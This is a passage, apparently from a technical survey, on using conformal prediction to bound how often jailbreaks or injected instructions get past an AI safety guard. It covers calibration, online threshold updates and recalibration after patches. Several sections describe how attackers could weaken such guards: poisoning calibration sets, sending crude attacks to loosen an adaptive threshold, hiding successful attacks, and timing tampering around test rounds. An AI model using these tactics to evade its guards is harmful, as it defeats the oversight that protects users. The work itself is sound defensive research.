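### Cheaper checks on individual predictions

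Instead of returning a prediction set, a system can give one label and check whether a change of limited size could have altered it. Standard randomized smoothing does this with about 2,000 noisy copies of each image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces most of that work with a proxy certificate, a quick test whose error rate is kept within a chosen limit by conformal risk control.

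The developer runs the full check on 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration inputs. The proxy then approves a prediction if the network gives it enough confidence on one noisy copy. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a label that the attacker has changed. Only inputs that fail the full check can cause false approvals, so the developer sets the confidence threshold high enough that the proxy rarely approves those inputs. To keep false approvals under attack below 5% with ε = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the rate on noisy copies of unaltered inputs must be about 2.7% or lower.

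On ImageNet with these settings, the full check approved 70.1% of images and the proxy 56.1%, with a measured false-approval rate of 2.3%. The proxy needed 51 passes per image, 50 of them to choose the label, compared with 2,000 for the full check. When the system ran the full check on every image that the proxy rejected, it used an average of 829 passes per image and approved 72.4%. That is more than the full check alone approved, because the proxy may make some errors.

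The savings shrink as ε grows. At ε = 0.5, the proxy approved 29.0% of images and the full check approved 54.7%. At ε = 0.75, the permitted rate on unaltered inputs would be about 0.08%, and certifying it would take about 1,200 calibration inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues give no result for this version of the proxy at that distance.

The full check's guarantee holds for each image, apart from a small chance of sampling error, while the proxy's holds on average over all inputs. The 5% limit on false approvals is also a share of all inputs rather than approved inputs, so if the proxy approves 56.1% of inputs, up to 8.9% of its approvals could be wrong.

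### Tampering with the calibration set

All these methods assume that the attacker leaves the calibration examples alone. This may not hold if a developer collects attacks from the public. Someone who wants a lenient guard could submit crude attacks that are easy to detect. If 100 of these are mixed with 99 genuine attacks, the threshold for α = 5% becomes the 190th smallest of 199 scores. That is the 90th smallest genuine score, so the bound for genuine attacks rises from 5% to 10%.

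If an attacker can alter at most m calibration scores but cannot add or remove any, the developer can preserve the bound by setting the threshold at the (k+m)-th smallest score instead of the k-th. This works because at most k−1 of the original scores lie below the correct threshold, and the attacker can move at most m more below it. With 99 attacks and α = 5%, the method tolerates four altered scores, but with five the guard has to stop everything.

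*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) makes less drastic adjustments by using limits on what the attacker can do to each example. The attacker may change up to m images by a limited distance or replace up to m labels. An optimisation program searches for the most cautious threshold that the data could have given before any permitted tampering, which takes a few minutes. The resulting sets keep their coverage for new, unaltered inputs, and the developer can add protection against altered ones.

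In the label experiment on CIFAR-10, the calibration sets had 100 to 150 images. Changing one label lowered ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. The adjusted thresholds restored coverage to about 90%, but the average set grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 for one changed label and 1.62 for two. Changes to the images could enlarge the sets more. If the attacker could alter every calibration image by up to 0.12, the average set had 3.2 labels, and at 0.25 it had 7.3.

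*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) covers a much more capable attacker, who can add, delete, relabel or completely rewrite a limited number of examples in both the training and calibration data. The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and bases the score on the classifiers' votes. It also splits the calibration data, builds a prediction set from each part and keeps the labels that appear in enough of the sets. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part according to its content, so adding or deleting one example affects only one part.

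With ten calibration parts and a 90% target, a label must appear in at least eight of the ten sets to be kept. If it appears in all ten, an attacker has to corrupt at least three parts to remove it. However, each part needs enough examples of its own, so a 5% error rate for each set requires at least 190 calibration examples in total.

Scholten and Günnemann also certify something different. For a particular input, they show that no permitted tampering could remove a label from the prediction set, or that none could add one. They prove average coverage only for clean data. Neither paper deals with an attacker who corrupts the feedback a system receives during deployment, although such attacks are a problem for methods that keep adjusting their threshold.

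### Calibrating on attacked examples

A developer can get much smaller prediction sets by calibrating on an actual attack instead of using a bound that covers every possible attack. The developer runs the attack on each calibration example, scores the attacked examples and sets the threshold as usual. Qian and Xing proposed such a method in November 2025, and a September 2026 method for detecting intrusions into computer networks also calibrates on attacked examples. Hu and Su similarly restored coverage by calibrating on answers that models gave under pressure.

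The conformal proof still applies if the new input goes through the same attack as the calibration examples. But the attack finds only one altered version of each input, and that version's score may be well below S⁺. An attacker who searches longer or uses another method can produce higher scores than the developer allowed for. An attacker who designs the attack around the finished threshold still breaks exchangeability.

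Jeary and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with PGD, a standard method that uses the network's gradients to search for harmful changes. Coverage of the ordinary prediction sets fell only to 87.8%, so calibrating on the attacked images would have raised the threshold only slightly. The verified sets, by contrast, had 98.6% coverage under the same attack and were more than twice as large. Their coverage might have been this high because the attack was not strong enough to lower it further or because the verifier's bounds were loose, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

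Larger changes can do far more damage than this. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that attacks reduced the coverage of an ordinary classifier's prediction sets almost to zero, even when the changes were very small. The tests of the robust methods also used particular attacks. Such tests can expose a mistake in a proof or its implementation, but only the proof establishes the guarantee against every change within ε.

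### Attacks that make the sets larger

An attacker may also want to make prediction sets too large to be useful. OPSA, an attack published in 2025, does this instead of breaking coverage. A system that acts only when the set contains one answer would then send every decision to human reviewers, and the attacker could overload them without causing any coverage errors.

Robust coverage doesn't prevent an attacker from adding wrong labels to the set, since a set that contains every label always covers the true one. Raising the threshold to protect coverage may even make this attack easier, because it leaves more wrong labels close to entering the set. A verifier could help by showing that a wrong label's score stays above the threshold everywhere within ε of the input. This would be a guarantee about one input, like Scholten and Günnemann's guarantee that no permitted tampering can add a label.

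### Small edits and rewritten text

For text, distance usually means the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested proxy certificates on a language model that sorts news articles into four topics, with an attacker who could insert a few tokens.

| Tokens inserted | Approved by the full check | Approved by the proxy |
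|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The measured rate of false approvals stayed below the 5% limit, but the proxy approved almost nothing with five inserted tokens. Hu and Su's six fabricated messages were much longer than five tokens, as are most instructions an attacker might hide in an email.

A guarantee for small edits to harmless messages does not apply to a jailbreak written from scratch, because that jailbreak is not a slightly altered version of any harmless message. An altered photograph does have an unaltered original, which comes from the same source as the calibration photographs.

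A developer could use known attacks as the originals instead. The guarantee would then cover an attacker who takes an attack like those in the calibration set and changes a few tokens to get past the guard. This might help against misspellings and inserted symbols. It would not cover a paraphrase, which can replace nearly every word without changing the request.

Token distance is also a poor measure of meaning, since deleting the word "not" can turn a harmless instruction into a harmful one. If ε were large enough to cover every possible rewriting, every message would be within ε of every other. S⁺ would then be the highest score any message can get, and the guard would have to stop every conversation.

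## Adjusting the threshold while attacks arrive

The methods described so far set a threshold before new attacks arrive. A developer who finds out which attacks succeed can instead adjust the threshold after each attack. This approach, called online conformal prediction, needs no assumption about how attacks change. However, its guarantee holds only on average over many attacks, and it depends on accurate reports of which ones succeeded.

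### A working level that moves after each attack

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method on which much of the later work builds. The developer keeps a working error level αₜ, which can differ from the target α. In round t, the guard uses the threshold that ordinary conformal prediction would set for an error rate of αₜ. The developer then records errₜ, which is 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and computes the next level:

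αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ).

The step size η controls how fast the level moves. With α = 5% and η = 0.01, each failed attack raises the level by 0.0005 and each success lowers it by 0.0095, so one success cancels out 19 failures. The guard blocks everything if the level drops below 0 and nothing if it rises above 1.

Gibbs and Candès prove that for every sequence of attacks and every number of rounds T,

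|share of attacks that succeed − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + η) / (ηT).

The proof has three steps.

- The level always stays between −η and 1+η. A single update moves it by less than η. Once it is below 0, the guard blocks everything, so the next attack fails and the level rises. Once it is above 1, the guard blocks nothing, so the next attack succeeds and the level falls.
- Let α_end be the level after round T. When we add up all T updates, the intermediate levels cancel, which leaves α_end = α₁ + η(α·T − number of successes).
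- Rearranging gives (share of successes − α) = (α₁ − α_end)/(ηT). Because α_end lies between −η and 1+η, the difference α₁ − α_end is at most max(α₁, 1−α₁) + η in either direction.

With α₁ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the margin is 0.091 after 1,000 rounds and 0.0091 after 10,000. The argument involves no probabilities, so it holds against an adaptive adversary who knows the score function, the current threshold and the result of every earlier attempt.

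The proof assumes that every attack succeeds when the guard blocks nothing. But the model behind the guard may refuse some attacks itself, and the level can then rise above 1+η. The upper bound on the success rate, which matters most to a defender, still holds because it only requires that the level never fall below −η. The success rate exceeds α by at most (α₁ + η)/(ηT), which is 0.011 after 1,000 rounds in the same example.

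Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of stock volatility, with a 90% coverage target and η = 0.005. They show four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the moving level, coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would produce. Unlike stock prices, however, attackers can respond to the threshold a guard sets.

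A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the guard erratic. With η = 0.1 and a level of 5%, a single successful attack lowers the level to −4.5%. The guard then blocks every conversation, including harmless ones, until about nine more attacks have failed.

The guarantee also has a drawback when attackers do not adapt, because the level never settles. Suppose each attack independently has a 5% chance of success. Over a million attacks, the number of successes would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 218. With η = 0.01, the method keeps the total within about 100 of its expected value, so it has to keep adjusting the level to offset chance variation.

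*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) examines how much accuracy an algorithm must lose on independent data to guarantee long-run coverage on every sequence. If the permitted margin shrinks no faster than 1/√T, which is one percentage point after 10,000 rounds, an algorithm can stay within it on every sequence. On independent data, the same algorithm can also match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction up to a constant factor. The paper's algorithm does this by using the ordinary threshold and overriding it only when necessary to stay within the margin. If the margin shrinks faster than 1/√T, any algorithm that meets it must make larger errors on independent data.

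### What a long-run average permits

An average success rate near 5% still allows long runs of successful attacks. If α = α₁ = 5%, η = 0.01 and the first 1,000 attacks all fail, the level rises from 5% to 55%. The next 52 attacks can then all succeed, which lowers the level to about 5.6%. The success rate over all 1,052 attacks is 4.9%, just below the target. After six more successes, the level drops below zero and the guard blocks everything.

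An attacker can loosen the guard deliberately by sending crude attacks that it stops at almost any setting. Each blocked attack loosens the guard slightly, and 19 of them offset the tightening caused by one success. An automated attacker can produce them easily. At a level of 55%, the guard lets through more than half of the attacks in its calibration set, so she doesn't need an exceptional attack to succeed. If she sends all the attacks, the bound limits her successes to about 5% of her attempts in the long run, but she can choose which attempts succeed. If other people's failed attacks also loosen the guard, she may not need to send any crude ones herself.

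The guard can loosen even without such a plan if the developer counts every conversation as a round. If fewer than 5% of conversations are attacks, the level keeps rising until the guard blocks nothing. The developer therefore has to count only attacks as rounds, which requires someone to identify them.

A developer can limit bursts by capping the level, for example at 10%. The upper limit on successes still holds, because a cap can only make the guard stricter. In the example, at most 11 attacks can succeed in a row, compared with 58 without the cap. Over any stretch of L attacks, at most 0.05·L + 11 succeed. But the cap also prevents the guard from relaxing fully when attacks are easy to stop, so the guard may block more harmless conversations than a 5% target requires.

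### Meeting the target with a useless guard

As with ordinary conformal prediction, a guard can meet the target without looking at the scores. Here it can block everything in 95% of rounds and nothing in the other 5%, which *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calls "cheating". *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that a correct long-run average does not ensure reliable coverage at any particular time.

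Adaptive conformal inference can fall into this pattern by itself. Bastani and colleagues gave it 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so no threshold within the range of past scores could cover the next one. The method reached its target by accepting the whole range in most rounds. Its intervals had an average width of 1.839 out of a possible 2, compared with 0.526 for a method that followed the scores closely. An attacker who made each attempt look slightly more harmless than the last would produce a similar sequence, and the guard would block everyone most of the time.

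MVP, the method that followed the scores, aims for multivalid coverage. The developer divides the inputs into groups, which may overlap, and the possible thresholds into narrow ranges. For every group and range, coverage must be close to 1−α over the rounds in which the input belonged to that group and the threshold fell in that range. The cheating strategy fails this test because its coverage is 100% when its threshold is at one extreme and 0% when it is at the other.

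MVP keeps a running total of the coverage error for each combination of group and range of thresholds. It looks for two neighbouring ranges, one with too much coverage and the other with too little, and picks at random between two nearly identical thresholds on either side of their boundary. The attacker may know the whole history but not the result of this random choice. She could still disrupt coverage by placing scores between the two thresholds, so the theorem assumes a limit on how much probability she can put on any very narrow range of scores. Adding a little noise to the scores enforces this limit.

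In a test on stock data with artificial noise, Bastani and colleagues used 20 overlapping groups of trading days. MVP came close to its target in every group, while adaptive conformal inference fell short in most groups, by up to 10–20%. The proven guarantee is much weaker than this result. With 20 groups and 40 threshold ranges, the proven margin for any one combination of group and range exceeds 100 percentage points until that combination has occurred in more than 300,000 rounds. Bastani and colleagues think a better analysis would reduce the dependence on the number of groups and ranges.

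For a guard, the groups could be attack families or kinds of tool-call field. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that its group guarantees apply only if membership does not depend on that day's prediction, so a developer could not use them for a group such as "attacks that narrowly got through". Multivalid coverage is still a long-run average within each combination, so it does not prevent bursts of coverage failures.

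### Judging the threshold over every interval

Another way to rule out the cheating strategy is to penalise each threshold according to how far it was from the one needed. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the quantile loss. If a guard's threshold is too low to stop an attack, the loss is 1−α times the shortfall, and if it is higher than necessary, the loss is α times the excess. With α = 5%, the loss from a shortfall is 19 times the loss from an equal excess. Regret is the total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight.

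If the thresholds needed are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fixed threshold is 0.95, with an average loss of 0.024 per round. Alternating between the extremes has an average loss of 0.048, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which a small regret bound rules out.

Small regret over a year can still hide a bad week, so Bhatnagar and colleagues limit it over every interval. Their method, SAOCP, runs many copies of a simpler online method. The copies start at different times and run for limited periods, and those that have done well recently get more weight. For every interval of k rounds,

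regret ≤ 15·D·√(k(ln T + 1)),

where D is the largest threshold that could be needed. With T = 10,000, D = 1 and α = 5%, this exceeds the largest possible regret for any interval shorter than about 2,500 rounds. It therefore cannot exclude the burst of 52 successes. Bhatnagar and colleagues also point out that without further assumptions, a regret bound does not imply a coverage bound, or the reverse.

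SAOCP did better in tests than its bound suggests. Bhatnagar and colleagues ran one forecasting model on 414 hourly time series and measured how far coverage strayed from 90% in the worst 20-step window of each. The average deviation was 14 percentage points for SAOCP, 18 for an extension of adaptive conformal inference, and 25 for ordinary conformal prediction recalibrated on all past data. The tests did not include an attacker looking for moments when the method was weak.

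### Successes that nobody reports

All these methods assume that the developer finds out whether each attack succeeded, but someone who has extracted forbidden instructions has no reason to tell the developer. If the developer counts unreported successes as failures, the method will loosen the guard when it should be tightening it.

If the developer learns of only a random fifth of the successful attacks, the update moves the reported success rate towards 5%, so the true rate approaches 25%. If nobody reports any successes, the level rises by 0.0005 per attack, and a guard that started at 5% blocks nothing after about 1,900 attacks. Counting blocked harmless conversations as failed attacks loosens the guard further.

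Three papers from 2026 study weaker forms of feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, Yang, Kim and Park (2026) allow an adaptive adversary. Their system receives the true label if its prediction set contained it, and otherwise learns only that the set missed. They treat choosing among K thresholds as a bandit problem, in which a player sees only the reward of the chosen option. Their method, OCP-Unlock+, also uses the fact that when one set misses the label, every smaller set would have missed it too.

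The theorem states that with probability at least 1−δ,

error rate − α ≤ ℓ·(4.15·√(K ln K / T) + other terms that shrink with T) + C(T),

where ℓ is the range of the loss function. The difficulty is C(T). If N of the T sets miss the label, one part of C(T) is

α · (N/T) · [(1−α)/α − (T−N)/N] = N/T − α.

This is the left-hand side of the inequality, so it cancels, and the theorem as stated does not bound the error rate. The paper's evidence that C(T) becomes small is experimental.

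In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 200 thresholds and a 15% error target. The error rate of OCP-Unlock+ approached the target even when the score function changed over time. MVP, which received every label, also approached the target and produced smaller prediction sets. Even if C(T) were zero, the 4.15 term would allow an excess of about 36 percentage points at these settings.

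The larger problem for a guard is that the system still has to learn of every miss, so OCP-Unlock+ does not help with successful attacks that nobody reports. Adaptive conformal inference with a fixed calibration set already works without the labels, because its update uses only whether an error occurred.

### Reports that are wrong

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, allow any pattern of wrong reports, including one chosen by an adversary. This is the online counterpart of tampering with a calibration set. They apply the update directly to the threshold, with scores between 0 and B. Let M be the number of successes reported as failures, and F the number of failures reported as successes. Then the distance between the true error rate and α is at most

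(B+η)/(ηT) + |F−M|/T + max(αM, (1−α)F)/T.

The first term is the margin with perfect reports. The second reflects the imbalance between the two kinds of wrong report, which push the threshold in opposite directions. The third accounts for the extra drift when wrong reports push the threshold outside the range of possible scores.

Wang and colleagues remove the last term by ignoring reports when the threshold is outside the range. The system is then accepting either every answer or none, so it knows the outcome without a report and can apply the correct update.

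Filtering helps much less against unreported successes than against false reports of success. With α = 5% and errors in 3% of rounds, unreported successes add 3.15 points to the ordinary bound, while false reports add 5.85. Either kind of error adds 3 points to the filtered bound.

A more elaborate version, AC-ROCP, uses occasional test rounds to estimate how often reports are wrong, then uses that estimate to correct later updates. In a test round, it returns either every label or none, which determines the true outcome, and compares that outcome with the report. If each report has the same probability of being wrong, and that probability is below one half, the error rate approaches α as both the number of rounds and the number of tests grow.

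An adversary who controls the reports can do more damage. In this setting, AC-ROCP tests the first round of each block and assumes the rest of the block is similar. If at most 10 of every 100 reports differ from the first in whether they are correct, the remaining margin is about 10 percentage points. An attacker who knows the schedule could tamper only with the untested rounds.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 CIFAR-100 images with a 10% error target and flipped reports at random. The ordinary method's coverage approached 100%, well above the 90% target, and its prediction sets contained nearly all 100 labels. Filtering reduced the problem, and AC-ROCP stayed near 90% coverage after 50 test rounds.

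Random flips mostly produce false alarms, because most predictions are correct. If one report in ten is wrong, false alarms alone can bring the reported error rate to 10%, and the method responds by pushing the true error rate towards zero. Attackers who hide their successes have the opposite effect, which this experiment doesn't test.

The test rounds would also work less well. With a 10% target, 45 of the 50 rounds return every label, which for a guard means blocking everything. The developer can find false alarms in these rounds, but not unreported successes. To estimate how many there are, the developer would have to let real attacks through, and five attempts would give a very rough estimate.

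Another option is to combine several sources of feedback. *ACon²* (Park, Bastani and Kim, 2022) does this for price feeds used by blockchain programs, where an attacker may manipulate a limited number of sources and nobody observes the true price. It computes a prediction set for each of K sources and, if the attacker may control up to b of them, keeps the values that appear in at least K−b of the sets. The guarantee assumes that each source's prices follow the same distribution as the true price. A developer could ask several judges whether an attack succeeded, but the corresponding assumption would fail if the judges all overlooked the same kind of attack.

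### Paying for the right answer

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) does not use reports. In each round, the system either outputs a prediction set and never learns whether it was right, or outputs no set and pays for the true label. A guard could get that label by sending the conversation to a human reviewer.

Their method, OCPQ, pays in a random fraction T^(−1/3) of rounds. Each time, it works out what every threshold would have earned, and it scales up these results to make up for the rounds it did not see. It then favours the thresholds with the highest estimated totals. The expected share of rounds in which it outputs a set containing the true label is at least

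1 − α − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where m is the number of possible thresholds. A round in which the system pays for the label counts as a miss.

The proof uses the method's reward rule, under which a set with every label earns 1−α, a set from a tighter threshold earns up to 1 if it contains the true label, and a miss or a paid round earns nothing. Always including every label would earn (1−α)T over T rounds, so the best fixed threshold earns at least that much. If the method earns at most R less than the best fixed threshold, it earns at least (1−α)T − R. Each round earns at most 1, and only rounds that cover the true label earn anything, so the method covers the true label in at least (1−α)T − R rounds.

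Skalse and colleagues tested OCPQ on prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. They trained a small classifier, using only plainly worded prompts, to label each prompt as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. It correctly labeled 78.5% of 8,584 new plainly worded prompts and 59.1% of 6,404 prompts reworded to evade a safeguard.

On the reworded prompts, with a coverage target (1−α) of 75% and 64 thresholds, the method covered the true label in 72.1% of rounds. Its prediction sets contained three of the 14 labels on average. With 32 thresholds, it queried about 5% of labels. At the same coverage, its sets were only somewhat larger than those of adaptive conformal inference, which used every label.

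With 6,404 prompts and 32 thresholds, the guaranteed coverage is about 25 percentage points below the target, so even a 95% target guarantees only 70%. Reducing this gap to 5 points would take about 840,000 rounds and roughly 9,000 paid labels. A prediction set can also contain both "safe" and the correct risk, which covers the truth but leaves the guard without a decision.

The proof assumes an oblivious adversary. The WildGuardMix prompts were written to evade safeguards, but nobody rewrote them in response to OCPQ's decisions. Skalse and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to those decisions to future work.

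A developer could combine random review with the update of Gibbs and Candès. Reviewers would check a random 5% of all conversations, including those the guard blocked, and the developer would update the level only when reviewers found an attack. With α = α₁ = 5% and η = 0.01, the telescoping proof shows that the number of successful attacks in the sample is at most six more than 5% of the sampled attacks. If attackers cannot predict which conversations reviewers will check, the expected excess over all attacks is at most 6/0.05 = 120 successes, or 1.2 percentage points over 10,000 attacks.

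This bound holds against adaptive attackers and does not require anyone to report a success. But the level moves only a twentieth as often, so a burst of 52 successes could grow to about 1,000. The reviewers must also recognise the successes they see, because the bound covers only those they record.

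## What happens to the bound when the model is patched

A developer who finds a successful attack can patch the model to block it. This may mean retraining the guard that scores conversations, the language model behind the guard, or both. The patch usually makes the system safer against known attacks, but the old bound loses its basis because the threshold still comes from the earlier version's scores.

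### Why the threshold goes stale

The conformal proof ranks a new attack's score among the calibration scores. After a patch, the new version of the model computes the new score, while the old version computed the calibration scores, so the scores are not exchangeable even if the attacks still are.

Suppose a guard blocks conversations that score 0.60 or less but lets through 5% of attacks. A patch then raises every attack's score by 0.05. Attacks that used to score between 0.55 and 0.60 now get through, and if they make up 8% of all attacks, the success rate rises from 5% to 13%. This happens even though the attacks are the same and the guard still ranks them in the same order. Raising the threshold to 0.65 would restore the 5% rate. If the patch had instead lowered all scores by 0.05, including those of harmless conversations, the old threshold would have blocked more harmless conversations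 than necessary to keep the rate at 5%.

Patching only the language model can also change the scores, because the guard reads the model's replies. The old bound still holds if the patch never lets through an attack that the earlier version stopped. A developer can be sure of this after adding a second filter and changing nothing else, but not after retraining a model.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, separate the effect of a changed model from that of changed inputs:

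loss of coverage ≤ M · L · d(old model, new model) + total variation distance between old and new inputs.

Here d measures how far the model's parameters have moved, L limits how much a score can change per unit of that distance, and M limits how densely the scores are packed. If attackers do nothing, the second term is zero and the first remains. Developers cannot easily use this bound to decide whether a patch is small enough to ignore, because nobody knows a useful value of L for a large language model.

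### Coverage lost to ordinary fine-tuning

Shihab and colleagues measured the effect by fine-tuning models on one task after another while keeping the original thresholds. They used Pythia (410 million and 1.4 billion parameters), Llama-3 (1 and 8 billion), and Mistral (7 billion). Seven of their eight task sequences involved classification or multiple-choice questions, including the GLUE and SuperGLUE language benchmarks, moves from general questions to legal or medical ones, exam questions of increasing difficulty, changing news topics, and a mixture. The eighth moved from general questions to writing code, where the conformal theory does not directly apply.

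The coverage target was 90%. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over the GLUE sequence, while its accuracy changed by at most three percentage points. Across the seven classification sequences, models lost on average 3.4 times as much coverage as accuracy.

A threshold that isn't recalibrated can be too strict after one update and too lenient after another. When Pythia-1.4B learned to judge whether film reviews were positive, its coverage on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34. Coverage rose to 0.97 after training on MNLI itself and reached 1.00 by the end of the sequence.

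MNLI is a weak example of accuracy holding up when coverage collapsed. Accuracy changed by only two points, but it started at 30% on a task with three possible answers. The model was already doing no better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Shihab and colleagues then looked for measurements that predict the change in coverage. In the Pythia-1.4B experiment, the change in accuracy explained 18% of the variance, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between old and new scores explained 89%. The second result follows partly from the definitions, because the change in coverage is the gap between the two score distributions at the threshold, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest such gap. The accuracy result is more informative for a developer, because it means that an accuracy test after an update reveals little about whether the threshold still works. Measuring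 the score distance requires labelled examples, and a developer who has suitable held-out ones can use them to recompute the threshold instead.

Ten standard methods for preserving accuracy during repeated fine-tuning still left coverage losses of 23 to 30 points on the mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B. The best of them, which mixed 5% of the old training data into each update, lost only 1.7 points of accuracy but 22.8 points of coverage.

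Recalibration worked much better. On the same model and sequence, Shihab and colleagues compared keeping the old threshold with five ways of recalibrating.

| Strategy after each update | Coverage loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 33.1 |
| One threshold, from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| Rescale the model's probabilities for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold, from all tasks' held-out examples | 5.6 |
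| A threshold for each task, from 200 held-out examples | 1.8 |
| A threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh examples | 1.1 |

The single threshold from all tasks falls short because it guarantees coverage only on average, as does a single threshold for several attack families. The 1.8-point gap that remains with separate thresholds is about what chance would produce, since coverage has a standard deviation of 2.1 points across calibration sets of 200.

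These experiments involve ordinary fine-tuning, not security patches, and coverage here means that a prediction set contains the right answer. Each update used 10,000 training examples, so a patch built from a few jailbreaks might move the scores much less. But such a patch targets attacks that have just got past the threshold, so the changes may be concentrated where they affect coverage most.

### How to recalibrate after a patch

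For their email guard, Bista and colleagues set out a procedure to follow after any change to the model or its prompt. Adapted to a bound on attack success, the procedure has four steps.

1. Finish the patch and freeze everything that affects the score, including the prompt and the number of runs the system averages.
2. Gather held-out attacks that played no part in building or choosing the patch.
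3. Run them against the frozen version and record their scores.
4. Compute the threshold from these scores, then deploy.

New attacks are harder to collect than the legitimate emails Bista and colleagues use, and rescoring them can take more work. An email stays the same when the guard changes, but in a conversation the attacker reacts to the model's replies. If a patch changes the third reply, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer shows what the attacker would have done, so the developer has to rerun the attack with a live or simulated attacker. Rescoring the old transcript is enough only if the patch affects only the guard.

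Shihab and colleagues prove that a developer can reuse the same held-out set to score every version of a model and keep the guarantee each time, as long as no update trains on that set and new examples still resemble it. This works well for a fixed task such as classifying film reviews. The conditions are harder to meet for attacks, because developers usually build patches in response to the attacks that succeeded.

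A calibration set can also influence the choice of patch without entering the training data. Suppose a developer prepares 20 candidate patches, all with a true attack success rate of 10%, and tests each on the same 100 attacks. If the results are independent, the best candidate will show only about five successes. A developer who deploys that candidate and calibrates it on those 100 attacks will get a threshold that is too lenient, even though no patch was trained on them. To avoid this, the developer can choose the patch with one set of attacks and calibrate it with another.

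### Testing a patch on the attacks behind it

Suppose a developer runs 100 attacks against a model and 10 succeed. The developer trains a patch on those 10 and runs the same 100 again, and none succeeds. Applying the conformal formula to this result gives a bound of 1/101, or about 1%.

The patch may have taught the model only to recognise those 10 attacks, in which case fresh attacks from the same source still succeed about 10% of the time. If the patch also stops half of the similar attacks that the developer has not seen, the true rate is about 5%. In both cases, the old set gives no successes in 100. Testing 100 fresh attacks would almost certainly distinguish a rate of 10% from a rate near zero, because at 10% the chance of seeing no successes is about one in 38,000.

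The developer cannot fix the calculation by dropping the 10 attacks and using the other 90. The developer did not train the patch on those 90, but they are in the set because the previous version stopped them, so they are easier to stop than a typical attack.

Old attacks are still useful for regression testing, which checks whether an update has undone earlier protection. If one of the original 100 now succeeds, the developer has found a real weakness. But the failure of all 100 would not support a bound on new attacks.

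The order in which a developer uses an attack for testing and training matters more than the number of times it is used. The developer can test the current version on a new attack, record the result, and only then add the attack to the training data for the next version. The recorded results are a fair sample of how successive versions performed against attacks they had not seen. But if the developer patches after every few attacks, the results give little information about any one version.

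A developer who wants a bound for each version needs a new set of attacks each time. The smallest set for a 5% bound is 19 attacks, so daily patches would require 6,935 new attacks a year. A 1% bound would require 36,135. These attacks should come from people or programs trying to break the current version. Attacks written against the previous version don't reflect what attackers have changed in response to the patch, even if the developer never used those attacks in training.

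### One claim for many versions

If each version has its own valid 5% bound, then an attack on a version picked at random succeeds at most 5% of the time, so a claim about the average over a year needs no further correction. A correction is needed if the developer wants to say, with 95% confidence, that every version released that year had a true success rate of at most 5%. Each new calibration set could produce an unlucky threshold, so the chance that at least one version exceeds 5% grows with the number of versions.

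The standard solution is to divide the permitted 5% chance of being wrong equally among the versions. With 12 versions, each gets about 0.42%. The chance that at least one threshold is too lenient is then at most 5%. This holds even if each patch depends on the test results of earlier versions, as long as each calibration set consists of fresh, independent attacks.

| Versions | Confidence needed for each | Fewest attacks per version | Total |
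|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 | 59 |
| 12 | 99.58% | 107 | 1,284 |
| 365 | 99.986% | 174 | 63,510 |

With these minimum numbers, the developer has to set each threshold at the highest calibration score, so that the guard stops every calibration attack.

The number of attacks needed for each version grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of versions. A developer who does not know how many versions there will be can give version v a share of 5%/(v(v+1)). These shares add up to at most 5% however many versions there are. The first version then needs 72 attacks, the twelfth needs 157 and the 365th needs 289.

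The developer could also make a claim about a single attacker who makes one attempt against each of 12 versions. To keep the chance of any success to 5%, the developer has to divide the attack success rate itself by 12 and certify about 0.42% for each version. That takes at least 239 attacks per version, and this minimum grows in proportion to the number of versions.

### Noticing that a bound is stale

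An alarm could help when a supplier updates a model without notice or when attackers change their methods, but developers don't need one to tell them they have patched their own model. Malware researchers have worked on a similar problem for years, because malware authors keep rewriting their programs to avoid detection. In a keynote talk, Cavallaro (2023) observed that attackers respond immediately to new detection systems, which often breaks the assumption that old and new data come from the same distribution.

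Cavallaro and others responded by using conformal scores to detect such changes rather than to guarantee coverage. *Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) introduced a system that flags an ageing malware classifier before its performance deteriorates. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) revised the system and explained why it works.

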